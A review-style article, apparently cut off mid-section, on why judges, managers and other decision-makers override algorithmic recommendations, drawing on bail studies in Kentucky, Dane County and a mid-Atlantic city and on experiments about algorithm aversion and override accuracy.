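# When and why people override algorithmic recommendations: prejudice, benefit to the affected person, and responsibility shifting

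## What counts as overriding an algorithm, and how can researchers tell why it happened?

An algorithmic recommendation is advice, computed from recorded data, about what to do with a particular person, such as whether to release a defendant, reject an applicant or test a patient. Courts, employers, banks, hospitals and benefit offices use such advice but mostly leave the final decision to a person. An override, also called a departure or deviation, occurs when that person decides differently from what the algorithm recommended. Economists, psychologists, lawyers and computer scientists study overrides because algorithmic advice can affect people's lives only through the decisions of whoever receives it. Judges can make an accurate tool useless by ignoring it, or reduce the harm from a prejudiced one by rejecting its worst advice.

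At a bail hearing in Kentucky in the summer of 2011, a judge had a few minutes to decide whether someone just arrested must deposit money to get out of jail before trial. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces the points table then in force. A new charge while another case was pending added seven points, and the lack of a verified local address and a prior misdemeanor conviction added two each. A defendant with all three had 11 points, which counted as moderate risk (6 to 13 points). The judge was told the risk level but not the score. Since June, state law had recommended no money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk. If the judge set money bail for this defendant anyway, she overrode the recommendation. She was the decision-maker, and the defendant, who might then stay in jail, was the affected person.

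### Predictions and recommendations

That hearing contains two outputs that people often lump together as "the algorithm": a prediction of what will happen ("moderate risk") and a recommendation about what to do ("no money bail"). Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, calls the step from one to the other a "normative mapping" and points out that the same prediction is compatible with many recommendations. Kentucky's legislature could have drawn its line below moderate risk instead of above it without changing any scores.

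In Dane County, Wisconsin, a tool called the Public Safety Assessment scores each arrested person's risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A separate formula then maps those scores, together with the county's resources and its tolerance for misbehavior, to a recommendation of either cash bail or a "signature bond" (release without a deposit). A more tolerant county could give the same person, with the same scores, the opposite recommendation.

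So a judge can override a recommendation even when she believes the prediction behind it. She may agree that the defendant is a moderate risk but think that moderate-risk defendants should post bail.

Albright orders decision systems by how much they rely on algorithms, from no algorithmic information, to predictions alone, to predictions with recommendations, to fully automated decisions. Strictly speaking, overrides are possible only when the algorithm makes a recommendation and a person makes the decision. But the distinction between a prediction and a recommendation isn't always clear. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, note that a doctor may read a high risk score as a recommendation to test the patient, even if the system doesn't explicitly give one.

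### Agreement and compliance

The agreement rate, which is how often people's decisions match an algorithm's advice, is a poor measure of the algorithm's influence because some decisions would have matched anyway. Suppose that 80 of a caseworker's 100 decisions match the recommendation, but 75 of them would have matched had she never seen it, because she and the algorithm rely on the same obvious facts. Then the advice changed five decisions. Those five are cases of compliance, which means deciding as recommended when one would have decided otherwise without the recommendation.

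The more informative fraction is probably five out of 25. Without the advice, she would have decided differently from it in 25 cases, and she changed her decision to follow it in five of them.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial in Dane County. The researchers computed a recommendation for every case but showed it to the judge only in a random subset. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 69.9% of 943 cases when the judge could not see it, and in 75.5% of 948 cases when the judge could. The difference is 5.6 percentage points with a standard error of 2.0, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 9.5 points. Someone who knew only the 75.5% would badly overestimate the recommendation's effect, because most decisions matched it even when the judge could not see it.

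Subtracting one agreement rate from the other counts the changed decisions correctly only if the advice never moves anyone away from what it recommends. Suppose that in the caseworker's office, the advice changed nine decisions to match its recommendation and four others to go against it. Agreement would still rise from 75 to 80, but 13 decisions would have changed. The two rates would be the same if only five had changed.

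### What the decision would have been

McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, formalize this reasoning using the potential-outcomes approach from statistics, which describes a cause by comparing what happens with what would have happened otherwise. For each case, they ask what the decision-maker would do if she received one recommendation, the opposite recommendation, or none. They call these her potential decisions. With two possible decisions in each of the three situations, there are eight patterns, which they sort into four types. Their example is hiring, but the table uses bail.

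| Response type | If told "money bail" | If told nothing | If told "no money bail" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | bail | bail | bail |
| Ignore | no bail | no bail | no bail |
| Comply | bail | bail | no bail |
| Comply | bail | no bail | no bail |
| Defy | no bail | bail | bail |
| Defy | no bail | no bail | bail |
| Change | no bail | bail | no bail |
| Change | bail | no bail | bail |

The types belong to a judge facing a particular case, so the same judge can comply in one hearing and ignore the advice in the next. McLaughlin and Spiess then make a monotonicity assumption: a recommendation can move the decision toward what it recommends or leave it alone, but never move it the other way. That removes the Defy and Change rows. What remains needs only two facts about each case. One is the active decision, A, which the decision-maker would take if the algorithm sent no recommendation. The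 other is whether she complies, C, which equals 1 if she would adopt whatever recommendation came and 0 if she would ignore it. Write R for the recommendation and D for the final decision, and code money bail as 1 and no money bail as 0. Then, whenever there is a recommendation,

D = A + C × (R − A).

If C is 1, the final decision is the recommendation. If C is 0, it is her own. An override therefore requires two things at once: her active decision differs from the recommendation, and the recommendation fails to move her. (The Comply type is slightly wider than compliance as defined above. It includes cases in which the recommendation happens to match what she would have done anyway.)

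Researchers see each case under only one message, so they cannot tell which type a single override or agreement is. Random assignment solves this problem for groups of cases, but not for individual ones. The active decision may also differ from the one the person would have made without the algorithm. For example, a manager who knows that the system flags doubtful applicants may treat an unflagged applicant differently than before the system existed.

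The monotonicity assumption rules out defiance, which McLaughlin and Spiess argue makes sense only under unusual conditions, such as when an algorithm is badly designed or the decision-maker's incentives conflict with the designer's. That seems fair for most tools, but the assumption seems less safe in studies of prejudice. A recruiter who learns that an algorithm marks women down might hire a woman they had meant to reject, partly because the algorithm recommended against her. An analysis that assumes monotonicity will miss this kind of defiance.

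### Weight on advice

Many experiments ask for a number instead of a yes or no, and there psychologists use a measure called weight on advice. The participant makes an estimate, sees the advice, and makes a final estimate. Then

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Someone who first guesses 143 pounds, sees advice of 163 and settles on 151 has moved 8 of the 20 pounds toward the advice, so she gave it a weight of 0.4. The weight is zero if she ignores the advice and one if she adopts it fully. The formula is the equation above solved for C, except that C can now also take any value between zero and one. This measure also has a practical advantage over court data, because the experimenter asks for the first estimate and so observes every participant's active judgment.

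Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) used this measure in an influential experiment, reported in *Algorithm appreciation*. They asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph and gave them all the same advice, 163 pounds (the truth was 164). Some read that the number came from an algorithm, others that it was the average estimate of earlier participants. Weight on advice averaged 0.45 when the advice was attributed to the algorithm and 0.30 when it was attributed to people. The advice was identical, so the difference must come from the label. Logg and colleagues called this preference algorithm appreciation.

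*Algorithm Aversion*, a better-known 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, had found the opposite. In one experiment, 361 people played an admissions officer and forecast how well business students had done. Before the paid part began, some participants watched a statistical model make 15 forecasts, some made their own and saw how they turned out, some did both and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their bonus over ten rounds. The model's forecasts were worth $1.78 on average, against $1.38 for the participants' own. People who had seen the model forecast, and so had seen it make mistakes, were nevertheless less likely to choose it than people who had not, even when they had seen it outperform them.

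Algorithm aversion now means giving an algorithm's advice less weight than its accuracy deserves. The two experiments conflict less than their titles suggest. Logg and colleagues point out that later writers often cite the 2015 work as proof that people dislike algorithms in general, even though its participants chose the model more often than themselves if they had not seen it make mistakes.

The opposite failure is automation bias, accepting an algorithm's advice without enough checking. In a classic demonstration by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, *Does automation bias decision making*, participants with an imperfect automated aid missed problems it had not flagged (errors of omission) and followed it when it was wrong (errors of commission). A review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, found little sign of automation bias in courts so far.

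Later researchers have mostly studied when each attitude appears. Jackson Lu of MIT and seven co-authors pooled 163 studies with 82,078 people in *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025). People preferred AI, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, when they thought it was more capable than humans and saw no need to tailor the decision to the individual. When either condition failed, they preferred humans by half a standard deviation. Another meta-analysis, *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), found a smaller average aversion among consumers (0.21 standard deviations) and concluded that such resistance changes quickly and is often an artifact of how researchers study it.

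This background is useful but explains only a little about overrides. A general taste for or against algorithms predicts how many recommendations a person rejects, but not which ones. The founding experiments also had no affected person. When participants guessed the weight of a stranger in a photograph, for example, a bad guess had no consequences for the stranger.

### Six explanations for an override

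Three explanations for overrides concern the affected person or the decision-maker's own position. People may override an algorithm because they reject its prejudice, because they want to help the affected person, or because following the recommendation and departing from it expose them to different amounts of blame. Three other explanations compete with these.

| Explanation | What drives the decision | What a researcher would vary to test it |
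|---|---|---|
| Rejecting prejudice | The advice systematically disadvantages a group because of a trait such as gender, race or nationality | Whether the algorithm is prejudiced, keeping its advice about this person the same |
| Benefit to the affected person | An override would leave this person better off | Whether the override helps or harms the person, and what it costs the decision-maker |
| Responsibility | Following or departing changes who takes the blame for a bad result | Who will answer for the decision |
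| Private information | The decision-maker knows relevant facts that the algorithm lacks | Which facts the decision-maker has |
| Own prejudice | The advice clashes with the decision-maker's stereotypes | The affected person's group, keeping facts and advice the same |
| Effort | Departing takes work, so people follow | How much work an override takes |

Benefit to the affected person is most plausible as an explanation for a cost-free deviation, an override that requires no money, effort or explanation from the decision-maker and doesn't hurt their reputation. Whether people would still override to help someone if it had these drawbacks is a separate question. Responsibility shifting means moving blame from the decision-maker to the algorithm, its designer or the institution that prescribed it. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model a related pressure as an extra loss that decision-makers suffer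 only when they depart from the advice and turn out to be wrong. A judge who expects that loss may follow a recommendation to jail someone even when her private information suggests that he is safe to release.

Private information is the most defensible reason to override an algorithm, and the usual argument for keeping a human in charge. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give expressions of remorse and a gang tattoo as examples of what a judge may notice and the data may omit. They also warn that judges pick up noise in the same way, such as a defendant's demeanor, or let their own fatigue affect the decision. These influences can feel the same to a judge as useful information.

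Prejudice produces selective adherence, in which decision-makers follow advice that fits their beliefs or stereotypes and reject advice that does not. The effort of overriding also matters, though it is easy to overlook. The law-journal article *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?* notes that Kentucky's judges could always override the recommendation but had to provide a reason. A busy judge may follow the advice simply to avoid the paperwork.

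People can also accept an algorithm's prediction but override its recommendation because they disagree about where to draw the line. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) treats this as a separate reason: a judge may override solely because she prefers to release more or fewer people than the algorithm recommends.

### Why one override fits several of them

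A Dane County judge might see a recommendation of cash bail and grant a signature bond instead. She might do this because the defendant's employer is in the courtroom, because she feels sorry for the defendant, because she thinks the tool overestimates the risk posed by young men, because she is prejudiced in favor of people like him, or because she is more lenient than the formula. In every case, the record shows only the recommendation and her decision. About the only explanation it counts against is fear of blame, since releasing someone against advice is riskier for a judge's reputation. A mistaken release becomes visible when the defendant vanishes or commits a crime. As McKay observes, nobody can see a mistaken detention, because a person held in jail never gets the chance to show that he would have come back to court.

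Looking at many overrides together reveals less about their causes than one might hope. When the Dane County judge saw the recommendation and departed from it, the judge was more lenient than the recommendation in 162 of 232 cases (70%). In cases where the judge did not see the recommendation, Ben-Michael and colleagues' table shows that the judge was more lenient in 195 of 284 disagreements (69%). Because the shares are nearly the same, the leniency of the overrides doesn't by itself show that seeing the advice prompted mercy or a reaction against harsh recommendations.

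To explain an override, researchers therefore need to know both why the person would have decided differently without the recommendation and why the recommendation did not change her mind. Private information, her own prejudice, sympathy and a different threshold can all explain the first. An objection to the algorithm's prejudice mainly helps explain the second, as do blame and effort, because they concern what it means to accept or refuse advice once it has been given. A study that observes only final decisions does not separate the two.

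### What each kind of study can separate

Vignette studies describe an imaginary case and ask people what they would do, or how much they would blame somebody else. The researcher can change one detail, such as whether the algorithm discriminates, and keep the rest fixed. This makes vignettes good for isolating prejudice and blame. Participants also know only what the text tells them about the case, so private information can't explain their overrides. But their answers have no real consequences, so people may report the override they would like to have made. *AI aversion or appreciation?* found that appreciation of AI is stronger in stated attitudes than in behavior.

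In paid experiments, participants' choices affect how much they earn. The experimenter can set exactly how much an override costs and can give participants information the algorithm lacks. McLaughlin and Spiess gave participants such information in an online hiring game with 25 invented applicants. Whether an applicant was good depended on the job and on the applicant's personality type. Only the participant knew the job, and only the algorithm had the personality type. The researcher therefore knows exactly when what the participant knew justified an override. These experiments are less realistic, however, because a small bonus matters far less to a participant than a career does to a judge.

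Natural experiments use real decisions and a change that the researcher did not arrange. Kentucky's 2011 law added recommendations but left the calculation of risk unchanged. Albright reasons that if recommendations work only by improving judges' predictions, bail decisions should not have changed. They did, which suggests that the recommendations altered the consequences judges faced for their decisions. However, the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had been ignoring, so Albright had to estimate how many and adjust for it. The result also doesn't show which consequences mattered, since less blame for a recommended release and more paperwork for refusing it would both push judges toward following the advice.

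Angelova and colleagues instead use the nearly random assignment of defendants to judges. They compare the rate of missed court dates and new arrests among defendants each judge releases with the rate the algorithm would produce if it released the same share of defendants. The two rates will match if the judge overrides only because she wants to release more people. If she overrides because she disagrees about who is risky, her rate will be lower when she predicts better than the algorithm and higher when she predicts worse. Nobody observes what jailed defendants would have done if released, so the researchers extrapolate from judges who release more defendants of the same kind. The method can distinguish judges who apply a different threshold for release from judges who assess risk differently, but it cannot by itself show whether a bad override came from prejudice or an honest misjudgment.

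Field trials take place in real institutions, and what they can explain depends on what they randomize. The Dane County trial, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe as the first of its kind on judicial decisions, randomized whether the judge saw the assessment. It therefore measures compliance in cases with real defendants and real consequences, which no laboratory experiment can do. But judges received the risk scores and the recommendation together, so the trial cannot separate their effects, and it varied nothing that would reveal a judge's motive for departing from the recommendation. A trial aimed at motives would have to randomize, for example, whether the judge must explain a departure or whether anyone outside the courtroom will learn of it.

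## How often do people override, and are they right when they do?

In the two American courts with the most detailed data, judges overrode roughly one in five bail recommendations. They rejected about half of the strict recommendations but fewer than one in eight of the lenient ones.

One of these courts is in Dane County, where Ben-Michael and colleagues ran their randomized trial. The other is in a large mid-Atlantic city, where Angelova and colleagues analyzed 37,855 bail cases from October 2016 to March 2020. Figures from other institutions are harder to find. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites one from Catalonia's prisons, where officials use a tool called RisCanvi to rate how likely inmates are to reoffend.

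Two experiments measured override rates. Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019), in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, asked 103 people online to predict whether real defendants from Florida would commit another crime within two years. After each prediction, participants saw a computer program's prediction and could change their own. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, gave 184 people in Switzerland recommended estimates of how American students had ranked on a math test, and let them submit or adjust each estimate.

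| Setting | What counted as an override | How often it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Dane County bail hearings, recommendation shown | The judge chose the other type of bond | 232 of 948 cases (24%): 48% of cash-bail recommendations, 11% of signature-bond recommendations |
| Bail cases in a mid-Atlantic city | The defendant went free against advice to detain, or stayed in jail against advice to release | 18% of 37,855 cases: 54% of advice to detain, 12% of advice to release |
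| Catalan prisons | The official disagreed with the tool | 3.2% |
| Online predictions about Florida defendants | The final prediction differed from the program's | 1,168 of 5,150 predictions (23%) |
| Predictions of students' test ranks | The participant changed the recommended number at all | 63% of 3,680 predictions |

### Why the rates differ so much

A court's overall override rate depends heavily on how often its tool gives harsh advice. The Dane County tool recommended cash bail in 35% of the cases in which the judge saw its advice, while the city's tool recommended detention in about 16%. If the city's judges had received harsh advice as often as Dane County's judge did, and had kept rejecting each kind of advice at the same rate, they would have overridden about 27% of recommendations instead of 18%. So Dane County's higher override rate doesn't mean that its judge trusted the tool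 less.

Override rates also depend on what counts as an override. In the Swiss experiment, changing an estimate by even one percentile counted. Such small disagreements rarely show up in yes-or-no decisions, because someone who rates the risk slightly higher than the algorithm does will usually still make the same decision. In the mid-Atlantic city, the researchers counted defendants as detained if they failed to pay their bail, so some overrides of release advice were cases in which the judge had set bail that the defendant did not pay.

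Catalonia's very low override rate may come partly from how officials use the tool. Agudo and colleagues describe a screen that first shows RisCanvi's assessment, then offers buttons to confirm or modify it. Officials never have to state their own judgment, so they may start from the tool's rating and adjust it too little. In the online study, by contrast, participants gave their own prediction before they saw the program's.

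Agudo and colleagues find the 3.2% disagreement rate worrying because only 18% of the inmates whom RisCanvi classifies as high-risk go on to reoffend. But the 18% figure doesn't show that officials should have disagreed more often. It doesn't measure the accuracy of the lower ratings, and an inmate can be much riskier than average and still probably not reoffend.

A low override rate can also mean that people already agreed with the algorithm. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues could check this because they recorded every prediction before and after the advice. Of the 5,150 first predictions, 3,692 already matched the program's. Participants switched to the program's prediction in 340 of the 1,458 cases (23%) where they had disagreed with it. They changed 390 predictions in all, but dividing that by the total gives only 7.6%, which understates the program's influence because most predictions already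 matched. In the other 50 changes, participants abandoned a prediction that had matched the advice. McLaughlin and Spiess's monotonicity assumption rules out such defiance, although some of these changes may just have been second thoughts.

Subtracting those 50 leaves a net gain of 290 agreements, which is 20% of the initial disagreements. The same calculation gives 19% for Dane County, where showing the recommendation reduced disagreement from 30.1% to 24.5% of cases. The courtroom and online survey results are this close partly by luck, since the Dane County figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 32%. Still, both results suggest that people who disagree with an algorithm mostly keep their own view.

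Changing the denominator can reverse a finding. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues concluded that the program's advice had a stronger effect when it predicted no new crime. Participants switched more often in response to that advice, but they had also initially disagreed with it far more often (1,149 times, against 309 for predictions of a new crime). As a share of initial disagreements, the net change was 18% when the program predicted no new crime and 26% when it predicted one.

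### Did the judge in Dane County override well?

The judge in Dane County had information the tool lacked, which might justify an override. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), an early report on the trial, the tool used only age and criminal history. The judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the incident. Sometimes the defense lawyer described the person's job, family and time in the area, and the prosecutor could add details about the arrest.

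Court employees gave the judge the scores only when the case number ended in an even digit. Nobody who brought charges could control the number, so which cases came with scores was effectively random.

The judge could err by granting a signature bond to someone who then committed a crime, or by demanding cash bail from someone who would not have committed a crime if released on a signature bond. Only the first mistake shows up in later arrest records.

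Randomization avoids this problem. About the same share of people in both groups of cases would have behaved well on a signature bond, and each of them received either a signature bond (correctly) or a demand for cash bail (unnecessarily). So if one group has more correct signature bonds, it must have fewer unnecessary demands for bail, by the same amount.

In the counts from Imai and colleagues, 494 of 943 people (52.4%) received a signature bond and committed no new crime when the judge did not see the tool's advice, compared with 503 of 948 (53.1%) when the judge did. Unnecessary bail therefore fell by about 0.7 percentage points. Signature bonds followed by a new crime fell from 22.4% to 21.3% of cases. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no significant change in either kind of error in the published analysis, which used slightly updated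 data and adjusted for differences between cases. When they looked only at cases in which the tool recommended cash bail, they again found no clear sign that seeing the recommendation led the judge to override it more accurately.

The advice changed some decisions in both directions. When the tool recommended cash bail, the judge imposed it in 43% of cases without seeing the advice and in 52% after seeing it. When the tool recommended a signature bond, the judge imposed cash bail in 15% of cases without seeing the advice and in 11% after seeing it. These shifts nearly cancelled out, so the judge imposed cash bail in about a quarter of all cases with or without the advice.

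Following the tool in every case would probably have been worse than letting the judge override it. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate that the tool alone would have produced substantially more unnecessary bail than the judge did. Overall, the data favor the judge if an unnecessary demand for bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a signature bond followed by a new crime. Below that ratio, the results are inconclusive.

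This doesn't establish that the judge knew more. In the cases where the judge did not see the tool's advice, the tool recommended cash bail 36% of the time and the judge required it only 25% of the time. A harsher rule will produce more unnecessary bail even if its risk scores are excellent. The published results also cover only about 40% of the trial's cases. According to Ben-Michael and colleagues, the same judge decided the cases with and without the tool's advice, so the results may reflect one person's habits.

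### Comparing judges with the algorithm at the same release rate

Angelova and colleagues remove the effect of leniency by holding the release rate fixed. If a judge releases 85% of her defendants, they ask whether releasing the 85% with the lowest risk scores would have led to less misconduct, meaning missed court dates or new arrests before the case ends. By law, preventing misconduct was the only goal the city's judges could consider, so the researchers have a clear standard for a good decision.

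Defendants whom judges released against the tool's advice were 14.8 percentage points more likely to commit misconduct than those whom judges released in line with it. This gap doesn't by itself show that the judges assessed risk poorly, because a lenient judge who agreed with every risk score would produce a similar gap by releasing some high-risk people.

For the fairer comparison, the researchers need to know how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. They can estimate this because the assignment of judges was nearly random, so within a given shift and period, every judge saw about the same mix of people. If one judge releases nearly everyone whose risk score is below some cutoff, the misconduct rate among the people she releases is almost exactly the rate for the whole group below that cutoff, including the people whom stricter judges jailed.

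For most cutoffs, no single judge is reliable enough to use in this way. The researchers instead plot all 62 judges, with the share each one releases on one axis and the misconduct rate among those released on the other. They draw a line through the points and extend it to a release rate of 100%. For all defendants, the line gives a misconduct rate of 14.7%. For those whom the tool recommended releasing, it gives 13.8%. Repeating this for other cutoffs shows how the algorithm would have performed at each judge's release rate. The measure of a judge's performance is then

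difference = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate.

A positive difference means that the judge chose worse than the algorithm would have.

The difference averaged 2.4 percentage points, compared with a misconduct rate of 15.9% among the defendants whom judges released. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and an estimated 69% did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. The 69% estimate is much less certain, because its standard error is 14 points and the true share could be anywhere from about 41% to 97%.

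These results measure each judge's overall record, not individual overrides, so judges among the 90% may have made many good ones. The estimates also depend on extending the lines correctly. When the researchers extended them only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about everyone beyond that point, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

A more serious objection is that the judges may have had other goals. They may have cared more about preventing violent crime than missed court dates, but when the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society, the result was almost unchanged, with 91% of judges doing worse than the algorithm. The judges may also have given up some accuracy to treat racial groups more equally. About a third did produce smaller racial disparities than the algorithm among defendants who were equally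 likely to commit misconduct, but these tended to be the more accurate judges, whereas such a trade-off would have made them less accurate. When the researchers repeated the analysis by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge, at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm in every group.

These checks can't rule out sympathy for particular people. A judge who released a risky defendant because the defendant had small children would look like one who had misjudged the risk. The law barred judges from considering such things, but the data don't show whether they obeyed.

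### What the better judges attend to

The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. The standard error is 6 points, so the true share could be close to zero or above 20%. But differences between judges weren't just luck. If a judge's estimated misconduct rate was one percentage point above the algorithm's in the first half of her cases, it was on average 0.69 points above it in the second half.

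A judge's experience, politics, law degree or override rate did not predict her performance. The only clear predictor was a past in law enforcement. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. That group is broader than the 10%, because it includes any judge whose estimated probability of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%.

The better and worse groups of judges overrode the tool at similar risk scores and for defendants who looked alike on the facts the tool used. To find out what separated the groups, the researchers trained a model to imitate each group's decisions using only those facts. The two models performed almost identically, and both did slightly worse than the tool. The better group of judges outperformed its model while the worse group underperformed its own, so the gap between the groups came from whatever the judges added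 to those facts.

This is the most informative evidence on whether people override because they know more than the algorithm. All of the judges had private information, and most of them made worse decisions because of it.

The judges usually decided before the hearing, based on a written report, so the researchers could read much of what the judges had read. The worse judges were less willing than the better ones to release defendants who had no phone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct very well. They were more willing to release defendants whose reports listed aggravating factors, such as a threat to the community, even though these factors did predict misconduct.

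The worse judges were also about 10 percentage points more likely to require money bail from defendants with the same risk score, even though the report didn't include information about what the defendant could afford. The better judges more often set conditions that addressed a specific problem, such as drug treatment or an order to stay away from a victim.

Irrelevant events also affected the two groups differently. After a judge handled the case of someone who, while awaiting trial, had been arrested for homicide or another serious violent felony, release rates over the next four shifts fell by 5.6 percentage points among the worse judges and did not fall among the better ones. Such a case is almost no evidence about the next defendant's risk, and usually a different judge had released the person. Across all judges, the drop was 10 points for non-white defendants and less than one point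 for white defendants. Misconduct among the people released did not fall detectably, so the extra caution seems to have had little benefit.

In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the better judges reported giving more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources when deciding whether to demand money, while the worse judges reported giving more weight to demographic facts, especially race. With so few judges, this is only suggestive, but it fits the court records.

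It is less clear how far these findings apply to other courts. Hearings in this city usually lasted under five minutes, judges typically asked the defendant no questions, and prosecutors almost never attended. A judge who hears more might learn more useful information, or might just have more irrelevant details to react to.

### People who know no more than the algorithm

Experiments can limit people to the information the algorithm uses. In Sele and Chugunova's study, participants saw the same nine facts about each student that the algorithm used, such as family income group and favorite subject. Participants earned more if their predictions were accurate. Some recommendations came from the algorithm and others from an earlier participant, but the two recommendations for each student were nearly identical. Another 108 people had to accept whatever recommendation they received.

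Being able to adjust the number made predictions slightly worse. The average error was 18.0 percentiles for people who could adjust it and 17.4 for those who could not. Yet the people who could adjust it were more confident in their predictions, with an average rating of 48 out of 100, compared with 41 for the others.

Participants were also less likely to correct the worst recommendations. They changed 60% of the recommendations in the quarter with the largest errors (at least 26 percentiles off), compared with 64% of the rest. When they did change one of the worst, they moved it by 9.6 percentiles on average, compared with 11.3 for the others. Sele and Chugunova conclude that people fail to act as an "emergency brake" when a recommendation is badly wrong.

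That conclusion seems too strong for the general case. The difference between 60% and 64% is small, and the participants had almost no way to spot a large error because they knew only the nine facts about each student that the recommendation was based on. Such a recommendation will be far off mainly when a student does much better or worse than those facts would suggest. A teacher might have caught some of these errors. The experiment does show that people change recommendations often, and feel better for it, even when they have no new information.

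The online study of Florida defendants makes it possible to estimate how many overrides were right. When there are only two possible predictions, an override is correct exactly when the algorithm is wrong. Let p be the share of the algorithm's predictions that are correct, v the share that people override, and r the share of those overrides that are right. Each right override adds a correct prediction and each wrong one removes one, so

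final accuracy = p + v × (2r − 1).

Overriding improves accuracy only if more than half of the overrides are right. In Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' study, the program was right about 68% of the time. People's final predictions were right 61.6% of the time and differed from the program's in 22.7% of cases. These figures imply that about 36% of the overrides were right. Overriding predictions at random would have been right 32% of the time, so the participants were barely better than chance at finding the program's mistakes.

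Participants departed from the advice more often in close cases, which is sensible. But whether the advice was wrong made no significant difference to how often they departed from it, once the analysis accounted for differences among the 50 defendants.

In a follow-up, participants learned after every prediction whether the defendant had reoffended, but their use of the advice didn't change. It also didn't change in another follow-up that paid participants for accuracy. Paying them to follow the advice did increase their use of it. Each version had only 20 participants, though, so it could have missed a modest effect.

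### Managers and doctors

Evidence from hiring is consistent with the bail results. Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied managers who could overrule the results of a hiring test. According to Angelova and colleagues' summary, the managers who overruled the test most often made worse hires. The comparison is between managers, so it doesn't show that every exception was a mistake. But if managers generally overruled the test because they had spotted something valuable that it missed, those who did so most often should have made better hires.

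The medical evidence is more mixed. Much of it concerns written guidelines, which are simpler than algorithms but raise the same question about when to make exceptions. Angelova and colleagues cite work by Jason Abaluck and co-authors on atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. Measurable differences in how patients respond to treatment did not justify most of the doctors' departures from the guidelines, and many doctors did no better than random choice. But Amy Finkelstein and co-authors found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do. This may be because doctors know when a guideline doesn't fit and use that knowledge for the patients they know best.

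Doctors can also make mistakes by not overriding. Agudo and colleagues describe an experiment on computer-assisted prescribing in which errors rose by 56.9% when the system wrongly indicated that a drug was unsuitable for the patient. Better predictions alone may not solve this problem. Nikhil Agarwal and co-authors found that algorithmic predictions did not make professional radiologists more likely to decide correctly, on average, unless the radiologists also received contextual information.

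### What an override costs as algorithms improve

Careless overrides do more harm when the algorithm is more accurate. Suppose people override 100 predictions at random. If the algorithm is right 68% of the time, they fix 32 mistakes and create 68, for a net loss of 36 correct predictions. If it is right 90% of the time, they fix 10 and create 90, for a net loss of 80.

Even a perfect supervisor should override a more accurate algorithm less often. An algorithm that is right 90% of the time makes only 10 mistakes per 100 cases. Someone who overrides 24 of those cases, as the Dane County judge did, will be wrong in at least 14 of them, and accuracy will fall to 86% at best. If an algorithm's accuracy is p, overriding it in more than 2 × (1 − p) of cases must reduce accuracy. That limit is 20% for this algorithm and 10% for one that is right 95% of the time.

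This arithmetic counts both kinds of error as equally bad, though one is often worse than the other. It also applies only when people override because they doubt the prediction, not when they have a different view of how much risk justifies jail.

The tools in most of these studies are far from 90% accurate. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools. When comparing a randomly chosen person who went on to misbehave with one who did not, the tools gave the first person a higher score between 64% and 73% of the time, depending on the tool. Guessing would do so 50% of the time. Most risk tools in use rely on older statistical methods and a handful of facts. High override rates are easier to defend for tools like these than for much more accurate ones.

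Angelova and colleagues tested replacing the city's points system with a machine-learning model that used the same inputs. The change reduced misconduct by a further 0.4 percentage points on average, and the estimated share of judges who did worse than the algorithm rose from 90% to 95%.

A more powerful model doesn't necessarily make better decisions. When Ben-Michael and colleagues gave the Dane County tool's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model that newer systems far surpass, its decisions would have led to more unnecessary bail than the judge's. Even a much stronger model would be limited by those inputs. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that machine learning gains most from rich data such as text, audio and video, while risk tools typically use facts such as age and criminal history.

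Larger gains would therefore probably require giving the algorithm more of the information the judge sees. Angelova and colleagues suggest adding the facts that the better judges used successfully. A system that could also read the police officer's account and the defense lawyer's notes would make fewer mistakes, and the judge would have less private information to justify an override.

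## Do people override an algorithm because it is prejudiced?

Some people override an algorithm because it is prejudiced, but telling decision-makers about the prejudice doesn't reliably make them reject its advice. In the largest experiment on the question, professionals followed an openly discriminatory system about as often as a fair one. In another experiment, participants weren't told about the prejudice and followed the prejudiced advice about 90% of the time.

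### An openly discriminatory algorithm

The largest experiment comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose whom to hire or lend to, with or without AI advice.

The applicants were real people. Earlier in 2023, 528 Italians and Germans had spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers and had decided how much they would repay a lender who gave them 100 points, which an investment would turn into 300. The researchers used these results to train models that predicted how well an applicant would do the sums or how much they would repay. The fair models used age, education, income and an interview score. The discriminatory models also used gender and nationality, and favored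 men strongly and Germans less strongly.

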